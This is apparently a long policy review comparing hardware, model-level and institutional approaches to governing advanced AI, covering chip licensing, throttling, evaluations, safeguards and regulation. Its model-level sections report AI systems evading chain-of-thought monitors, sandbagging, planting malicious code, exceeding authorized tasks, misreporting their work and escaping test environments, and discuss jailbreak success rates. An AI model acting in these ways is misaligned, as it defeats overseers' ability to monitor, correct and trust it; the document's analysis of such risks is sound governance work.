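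A meter can show that a model took more computation than its developer declared, but not what the model is able to do. A regulator who relied on it would still be just as uncertain about how compute relates to danger.

Metering can enforce a limit if the chip stops when it reaches it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add through firmware. The chip checks for a valid, unused licence, which is a signed message that allows it to run for a set number of clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace its work). When those run out, it needs another licence. Clock cycles are a convenient unit because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use.

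Firmware depends on the few security features that a chip already has. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to put thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip instead. Each would work independently:

1. The block starts with an allowance of zero when the owner turns on the chip. It generates a random number, and the owner passes this to the licensing authority.
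2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use the licence again.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops a small but essential function, such as directing data to the correct part of the chip.

The chip stops unless the authority keeps renewing its permission. Petrie chose this arrangement because the owner of a hidden chip could block any order to switch off by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

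Space on the chip is probably not the main obstacle, because the blocks would be small. Petrie estimates that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add the protections usual in smartcards and payment terminals. But even if those protections tripled the size of every block, the total would be at most 1.5 per cent.

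If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to issue 20 billion licences a day. Computers can sign that many messages, but a failure could interrupt much legitimate work. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. The authority would also need secure backups of its signing key, because if every copy were lost, all the chips would eventually stop working permanently.

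A chip could keep working in a limited way after its licence expires. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which the chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal performance, and compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers. Petrie and colleagues suggest a set of harmless uses that the chip would always allow, which they compare to a bill of rights.

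Licences could make stolen or smuggled chips useless if the blocks work as intended. They would not reveal what a licensed owner does with the chips, but an authority could refuse to renew a licence because of something it learned elsewhere, for example from an inspector or a whistleblower. The authority could then disable chips because of the owner's purpose, but only after people had discovered that purpose.

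### Rules that can change after the sale

A fixed limit is useful only while the assumptions about danger behind it hold. The flexHEG is meant to let the rules change. Its guarantee processor checks how someone is using the AI chip, and its secure enclosure protects both the processor and the chip from interference.

The guarantee processor would be a small computer with an open design, so rival governments could inspect it. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through it. It could recalculate a random sample of the chip's results to check that the chip had done the work its owner declared. It could then sign a statement that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit.

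Security hardware could also let a regulator test a developer's model without seeing the weights or revealing the questions to the developer. According to Petrie and colleagues, others have already built a prototype of such a test with existing hardware. A flexHEG could also halt training when a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. But a developer might train a model to do badly on such tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

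The guarantee processor could also restrict where a model can run by encrypting its weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them. Those devices would run the model only with certain safeguards in place, so a chip-level control would enforce a model-level rule. This would cover only models that had never left the protected devices in readable form.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic over the H100's fastest links to neighbouring chips would require computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's power. The figure is about 11 per cent for the much heavier traffic to its memory, and 0.5 per cent for the slower connection to the wider network. The lower encryption load is one reason to put the guarantee processor at the edge of the network. Another is that the network interface controller there is relatively easy to replace, so a third party might be able to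 add a flexHEG to existing machines. They also mention a prototype that monitors a chip through detailed power measurements, but it is far from the complete system.

The secure enclosure has sensors that detect attempts to open it. If they detect one, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign valid statements. A stricter version also disables the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

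Companies already sell secure enclosures for small processors that handle cryptographic keys. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out. Repairs are also a problem, since opening the enclosure would defeat its purpose. Designers could include spare chips, but the larger enclosure this requires would have more places to attack.

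To change the rules, officials would send the device a digitally signed update. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept it only if enough of the authorized parties have signed. If five governments held keys and an update needed three signatures, no single government could impose or block a rule. If all five had to sign, each would have a veto. A change to the whole system might require more signatures than a small adjustment to a limit, and an update could change who approves later ones.

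The choice of signatories therefore matters as much as the chip's design. A flexHEG whose only signatory is its owner lets the owner make credible promises, while one whose signatories are a group of states can enforce a treaty. Petrie and colleagues had hoped for a device that would reject any future rule requiring it to report on its owner. They concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because engineers would have to define such rules precisely in advance and write software that recognized them without error. Owners would therefore have to trust the signatories not to agree on worse rules later.

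Flexible controls also cannot determine the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues began with the idea that a chip could check every rule by itself, so that no authority would need to know where the chip was. They gave this up partly because, as they write, "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip". For some rules, the chip would have to share information with people who could investigate further.

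### Slowing a chip down

Most of the enforcement proposals either permit a computation or stop it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University propose graded controls that reduce a chip's performance while it is running a model.

Ma and colleagues used a simulator to model an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. A language model first processes the user's prompt all at once, then produces the answer one token at a time. The researchers measured how restricting different parts of the chip slowed each of these stages, and selected four controls. All four act on the memory system, which supplies data to the chip's calculating units. Three of them restrict the cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares.

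The table shows how much performance falls when a control cuts a resource to one eighth or makes the delay eight times as long.

| Control | Processing the prompt | Producing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the space in the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Lengthen the delay before the cache replies | 3% | 80% |
| Limit how often the cache can reply | 66% | 19% |
| Limit access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

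None of the four controls greatly slows both stages, so an operator would have to combine them to slow both. Three of the controls have the advantage that other work on the same chip can continue. They slowed six ordinary programs, from fields such as graphics and scientific computing, much less than they slowed the language model. The fourth, which switches off some of the chip's cores, slowed almost everything.

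Each control would need little extra hardware, at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits. The controls also act quickly, with the slowest taking about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect. At the stated clock speed, that is less than a tenth of a millisecond, although the paper gives it as 50 milliseconds.

Ma and colleagues argue that a graded response suits a threat that nobody can clearly classify as safe or unsafe. A complete shutdown makes sense when the threat is certain and severe, but otherwise it may needlessly interrupt a hospital or a bank. Cutting performance by 80 per cent makes an hour's work take five hours, which gives people time to investigate. The operator could instead keep up the pace by switching to a weaker model, which would also reduce the danger.

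The case for slowing chips after an alarm, rather than shutting them down, is similar to the case for minimizing regret. If nine alarms in ten are false, an operator who shuts everything down each time will soon be under pressure to ignore them. Halving the chips' speed is less disruptive when the alarm is false and still limits the damage when it is real. This works best for harms that grow with time, such as an AI system breaking into one computer after another. It would do little against a single dangerous answer, which would only arrive a few seconds later.

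The study does not develop a way to detect dangerous behaviour. Ma and colleagues suggest that a future chip might detect it, if researchers come to understand the inside of AI models well enough, or that a trusted authority might send a signed command. They also assume that neither an AI system nor a person can alter the hardware on the chip. Their results therefore show how strongly such controls could slow a chip in simulation, but not whether the controls would survive an attack. The tests covered running models, not training them.

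### Evidence of tampering

No one has shown that any of these mechanisms would withstand a capable owner with physical access to the chip. If the chips must be tamper-proof, there may be no point in continuing to develop them. Ansari proposes a lower standard that depends on the opponent. Cheating should be more expensive than complying for companies and well-funded criminals, while cheating by states should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

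Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's inspectors cannot physically prevent a government from breaking a seal, but other governments are warned when one is broken. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could adapt seals and cameras of this kind fairly easily.

Tamper-evidence is useful for AI chips because large training runs need so many of them that inspectors are likely to catch large-scale cheating by checking a sample. Suppose an owner has altered 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If an inspection always reveals an alteration, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered only 10 chips, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, but 10 chips could contribute little to a large training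 run. This reasoning would not hold if a few chips were enough to do serious harm.

It also fails if someone compromises the chips before they reach the data centre, since every chip in the sample would look the same. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. Inspectors would have to examine the design and the factory as well as the finished chips.

Petrie and Aarne explain that tamper-evidence can support an owner's claims about how it has used its chips, because the owner wants others to believe those claims and a broken seal would undermine them. But it cannot guarantee how the owner will use the chips in future. A government that no longer cares about being caught can break every seal on the same day and start training. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to disable the chips before anyone could bypass its protections, which is much harder to build. Even for verification,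 seals help only if inspectors can get in to check them and other governments are willing to respond.

### How close each mechanism is to use

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms proposed for governing AI through hardware. Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari sorted them into four tiers of readiness. Some mechanisms are in more than one tier because their simple versions are closer to use than their secure ones.

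| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud companies' billing records; workload classification in cooperative settings; power monitoring; physical inspection; export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | Location verification by software; chip registries; attestation with commercial hardware |
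| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering; proof of training; flexHEG; hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs; limits on networking built into chips |

The mechanisms an international treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari names on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware. A national regulator can demand a cloud company's records and punish it for false ones, but a government has no such power over a rival state. It would want evidence that does not depend on the rival's honesty, which these three mechanisms are supposed to provide.

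The first-tier measures require no new function inside the chip. Governments would use company records, electricity meters, inspectors and customs officers. These are mostly institutional measures applied to hardware, and they work only where officials can obtain the records or enter the building. The more ambitious proposals include controls built into the chip. A government that funded these controls today would be paying for research, with no assurance of getting a reliable device.

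The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Companies may have made progress they have not published. The throttling controls that Ma and colleagues proposed three months later would probably belong in the third tier, since they have been tested in a simulator but not manufactured. Their work addresses Ansari's complaint that policy researchers across the field call for hardware controls without describing circuits anyone could build.

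## The case for controlling models and software

Supporters of model-level governance argue that developers and regulators should directly test and limit what an AI system can do and how it behaves, because that is where the harm people fear comes from. Hardware controls instead deal with locations, chip counts and numbers of operations.

Suppose two biologists ask a chatbot about the same virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other to build a weapon. A chip could not distinguish the two uses, but the developer's software can use the wording of each question, the rest of the conversation and the account's history to decide whether to answer. It will sometimes make mistakes, especially if the biologist building a weapon claims to be working on a vaccine.

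Model-level control can also address small but dangerous models, which a compute threshold misses. A capability test works the same way however little computation went into training the model. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's own system for managing severe risks does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

Controls on models and software can also be changed quickly. A developer can update a filter in days and apply it at once to everyone who uses a model on its servers, whereas a new security feature in a chip takes years to reach most machines. This appeals to governments that cannot tell which danger is coming, because the controls can be redesigned after it appears.

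### Testing abilities and behaviour

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Companies use the results to place models on a scale. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

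OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on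 both.

OpenAI acted before it had all of this evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Kolt and colleagues wanted regulators to act on inconclusive evidence in roughly this way.

Choosing a level still takes judgement, and a model can be considerably more dangerous than its predecessor without crossing a threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, a safety report published with the model in June 2026, also covers Mythos 5, a configuration of the same model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

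Other evaluations examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different simulation to record how often models planted malicious code in other people's software when this was outside their assignment. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

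So Astra looked much safer than its predecessor in one test and much more dangerous in the other. Both sets of tests left out the usual safeguards, and AISI cautioned that the models may have behaved differently because they recognized that they were in a simulation. OpenAI modelled its test on a past incident. Good results are reassuring about a repeat, but they are evidently a poor guide to similar kinds of misbehaviour.

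### Layers of safeguards

Once developers know what a model can do, they try to keep its dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. They start with safety training, which rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and following its instructions. OpenAI tests the result with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

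The share that got through therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give an attacker about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. So developers add separate filters, called classifiers, that check requests and replies. A filter that caught nine in ten of the requests the model let through would reduce the attacker's chance over 20 attempts to about 16 per cent.

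Real attempts aren't independent, and a jailbreak that defeats the model may also defeat the filter. But 20 failed attempts make an account stand out. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity.

AI agents need a different kind of filter because they can do harm even without a malicious user. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI runs classifiers that read Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces while working towards an answer. The classifiers stop the task if they find signs of unauthorized behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools and takes significant computing power.

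The chain of thought is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. These were mostly tests in which people had asked for evasion, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the next released version was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

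Astra's filters may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action, but if a program is connected directly to the model, its task just stops. The claim that software controls leave harmless uses alone is therefore too strong, although the trade-off can improve. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

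### Limiting access and guarding the weights

Developers that stage access can rely less on filters, because they can decide whom to trust before deciding which requests to answer. OpenAI released Astra to the public with restrictions on advanced cybersecurity work. It first offered the unrestricted abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue vetting programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and offered Mythos 5 separately.

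This approach suits skills that both attackers and defenders need. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes a specialized model that OpenAI offered to a limited number of security customers in November. According to OpenAI, the model found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, which the company reported so they could be fixed. If OpenAI had suppressed the skill altogether, those flaws might have gone unfixed. But some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

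All these measures fail if an outsider or an employee steals the weights. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the security measures OpenAI recommends include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and running models in environments with restricted outgoing connections. OpenAI also encrypted the intermediate versions of Astra that it saved during development.

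A rival can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights by training another model on its output, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy can gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. Even harmless answers about programming may teach skills useful for attacks. The chain of thought is especially valuable as training material, so OpenAI hides it from users and tests whether attackers can extract it. In its internal test, the average success rate of these attacks fell from 54 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

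OpenAI made that improvement between September and November, which is good evidence of how quickly developers can repair software. It is weaker evidence about distillation as a whole, because a rival can still train on the answers that every customer receives. An update also cannot recover anything people copied before November.

### Tying safeguards to capabilities

Company safety frameworks combine these measures into "if-then" rules like those Xavier recommends for public bodies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting development among their shared features.

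Astra's development shows that a trigger can pause training and change the conditions of a model's release. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving other models, not because of a law on training compute. It kept a larger training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August while it strengthened the run's security. Astra's Critical rating changed the conditions of its release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating, having concluded that the new safeguards were sufficient.

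OpenAI did withhold the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in October, but that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model was also better at completing complex tasks because, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to give up before a task is complete. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some of those obstacles are limits its user set on purpose.

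OpenAI's reported decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behaviour is perhaps the best argument for looking at models directly. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to keep the same base model and correct its behaviour with further training. A rule about the size of the main training run would treat the faulty and corrected versions alike, and only tests of behaviour could tell them apart.

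The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it followed its developers' intentions, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The company may well have had good reasons to treat the two differently, but it both set the standard and judged whether the model met it.

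### Dangers outside the tests

Capability tests can miss dangers nobody imagined, as Al Ramiah and colleagues objected. Mengesha adds that company frameworks sort dangers into separate categories and have no triggers for harms that span several. For example, a model could contribute to a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems without reaching the biological threshold.

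Even for known dangers, a short test may miss what happens in longer use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in practice, since a user can gradually change the context until the model gives a harmful answer.

Models may also behave differently when there are signs of a test. OpenAI found more evidence of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model's mixed results on biology tests came partly from sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, though he offers this only as his best explanation of the data. If he is right, a low score is no longer good evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a framework that relies on scores would set its safeguards too low.

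Some tests become too easy to rule out more advanced capabilities. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, examines how the company decided that the model could not yet do advanced AI research by itself. In one experiment, the model made a program run 427 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold improvement that Anthropic had associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Because the tests could no longer rule out the ability to do such research, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions.

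One remedy is to make developers show why a model is safe instead of asking testers to show that it is dangerous. Developers could do this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. A safety case would help with unforeseen dangers if it relied on containment that works whatever the model tries. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI gains new abilities as it advances, which makes it harder to analyse than aircraft.

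### When other people have the weights

Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves. Safety training does not last, as the Llama 2 Chat case showed, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an AISI finding that removing it can take only minutes. Altering a model in this way takes far less computation than the threshold at which the EU would treat the person who did it as a new provider.

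Gomes points out that closed models have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers retrain them. But the developer of a closed model, unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, can inspect the customer's training data, test the altered model and withdraw the service.

O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a more durable safeguard, which tries to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge rather than training it to withhold that knowledge. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after the main training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

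The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering works best for knowledge that developers can separate from the rest. Skill at cyberattacks is harder to remove because it draws on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. The models tested were also small by current standards, so the experiment does not show whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from related science.

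Deep uncertainty makes this safeguard less robust. The developer has to decide what data to remove before training begins, and cannot apply a new filter to copies of the model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Software controls therefore lose their speed advantage if an unforeseen danger appears a year later. The alternative is not to publish the most capable models, but this has drawbacks too. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and argues that open weights are one of the main ways for other countries to build AI services that they control. He also expects restrictions to push some users towards services that nobody monitors.

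### Speed and the developer's cooperation

Model-level control does well on most of the criteria for handling deep uncertainty when models stay on the developer's servers. The developer can act early, reach every user at once, and revise safeguards as evidence comes in. It can usually reverse a mistake by changing a filter back or restoring an account. If the feared harm never comes, society will have spent money on testing and monitoring and had some work interrupted, but the computers and models will still be available for other uses. Withholding a release is a greater loss, though the company can still release a better version two months later.

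These advantages exist because one company controls the whole system, but that company can loosen a safeguard as quickly as it tightened it. OpenAI has an internal group that advises on safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's equivalent framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. In February 2026, the news site Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

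There is a serious argument for such clauses, because a careful company that stops while its rivals continue may do little to reduce the danger and may lose its influence over how others behave. But the clauses also make the safeguard weakest during a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks, so it is not robust in futures where rivals break their promises.

Safety also depends on the developer before a model reaches any customer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in the summer of 2026 the company's agents left their test environments and broke into outside systems. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but customer accounts and filters offer no protection during tests for which the developer has reduced the safeguards.

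Another OpenAI model got past a network restriction during training on 20 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a large technical improvement in two months, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, and most of the delay in September came after the alarm.

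Outsiders can reduce this dependence if they have enough access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may examine material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

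Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms are fairly strong for a voluntary arrangement, but they apply only to a company that agreed to them, and a developer that wanted to hide a dangerous model would not invite assessors in. To reach that developer, a government would need a legal power to inspect it, or evidence from the hardware that the model existed.

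## The case for institutions and resilience rather than choke points

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose giving governments legal powers over the companies that develop the most advanced AI, regardless of which models those companies are building. Other writers doubt that anyone can stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and would focus mainly on making society less vulnerable to them. Both proposals assume that a government can prepare without knowing which harm is coming.

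### Regulating the company

Every regulation needs a trigger, a test that determines whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the usual triggers for AI will not last. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill failed in September 2024, around the time OpenAI released o1, which does extra computation before each answer, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming.

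Legislators who use such a threshold also have to say what counts towards it. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy. A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could settle each of these cases. But American states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their figures to stay under the threshold.

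A law could instead cover any model that shows dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking for such behaviour, because a company that never tested for deception would find none and so escape the law.

They are no more supportive of regulating the uses of AI. In 2025 Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

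They propose a trigger based on the company instead. For example, the law could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because bad management can make a bank's products dangerous overnight. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

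Regulating AI companies rather than individual models would let the law address dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own two models that are fairly safe separately but dangerous when used together, such as a highly capable agent without biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

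The law might then require a covered developer to report regularly whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. A legislator can write that duty without predicting whether the next problem will be a pathogen or an agent that defrauds its users. The same is true of a duty to take reasonable care, which SB 1047 would also have imposed, because a court can decide afterwards whether the developer was careless about a danger the legislature had not foreseen.

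Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty. They would expect a law to require at least disclosure. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for risky decisions. The strictest might require operating licences and continuous inspection, as nuclear regulation does. They do not choose among these options, partly because they may disagree with each other.

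A company could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the trick would be obvious because so few developers are near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this. Their trigger avoids the technical problems of counting operations, but it still depends on the assumption, which supporters of compute governance largely share, that the worst risks will come from a few organisations with a great deal of money.

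### What the law requires now

Current laws impose some of these duties, mostly the lighter ones. The EU AI Act's duties on developers of the largest models became enforceable in August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are strong, but the extra duties for systemic risk still apply to particular models, identified mainly by a compute threshold.

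Three American states have passed laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its fullest duties on developers that have both trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that combining triggers in roughly this way could be a sensible intermediate step. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who disclose serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

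ARI complains that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. If so, a company could satisfy a disclosure law by publishing a weak framework and following it. The public would know that the framework was weak, which would be some help to journalists, investors and later legislators, but the disclosure would not make the model safer at release.

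The federal government has relied on less formal arrangements. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

ARI also reports that the Trump administration has regularly blocked the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria. The legal website Lawfare objects that a review whose standards are unknown is unlikely to make AI reliably safer, and that passing it may depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety. Such a review also comes too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally.

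Officials have also considered a self-regulatory organisation. Under the version Lawfare describes, every frontier developer would belong to an industry body whose rules had the force of law. Members could appeal its decisions to a government agency and then to a federal court. Such a body might revise its rules faster than Congress could, and would employ people who understand the technology. The obvious danger is that developers would write lenient rules for themselves, so a great deal depends on the supervising agency's power.

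### Defending the target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would keep many of these institutions but give up on limiting who can obtain powerful AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will transform society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor do not ask governments to rely entirely on that forecast, and they expect experts to go on disagreeing. They think numerical estimates of the probability of catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar disasters and no precise model from which to calculate one.

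So they look for policies that are robust and that people with different values could accept. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to train AI models restricts freedom in this way, but giving a hospital a grant to improve its computer security does not.

Non-proliferation fails both tests, in their view. The term covers any attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands, including export controls, licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so a restriction has to cover more and more people to keep working. Restrictions also leave the market with fewer models, which worsens the problem of shared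 defects that Kolt and colleagues raised. Shared defects similarly helped worms spread among Windows computers in the 2000s. And a society that has relied on restrictions will have few other defences when somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one.

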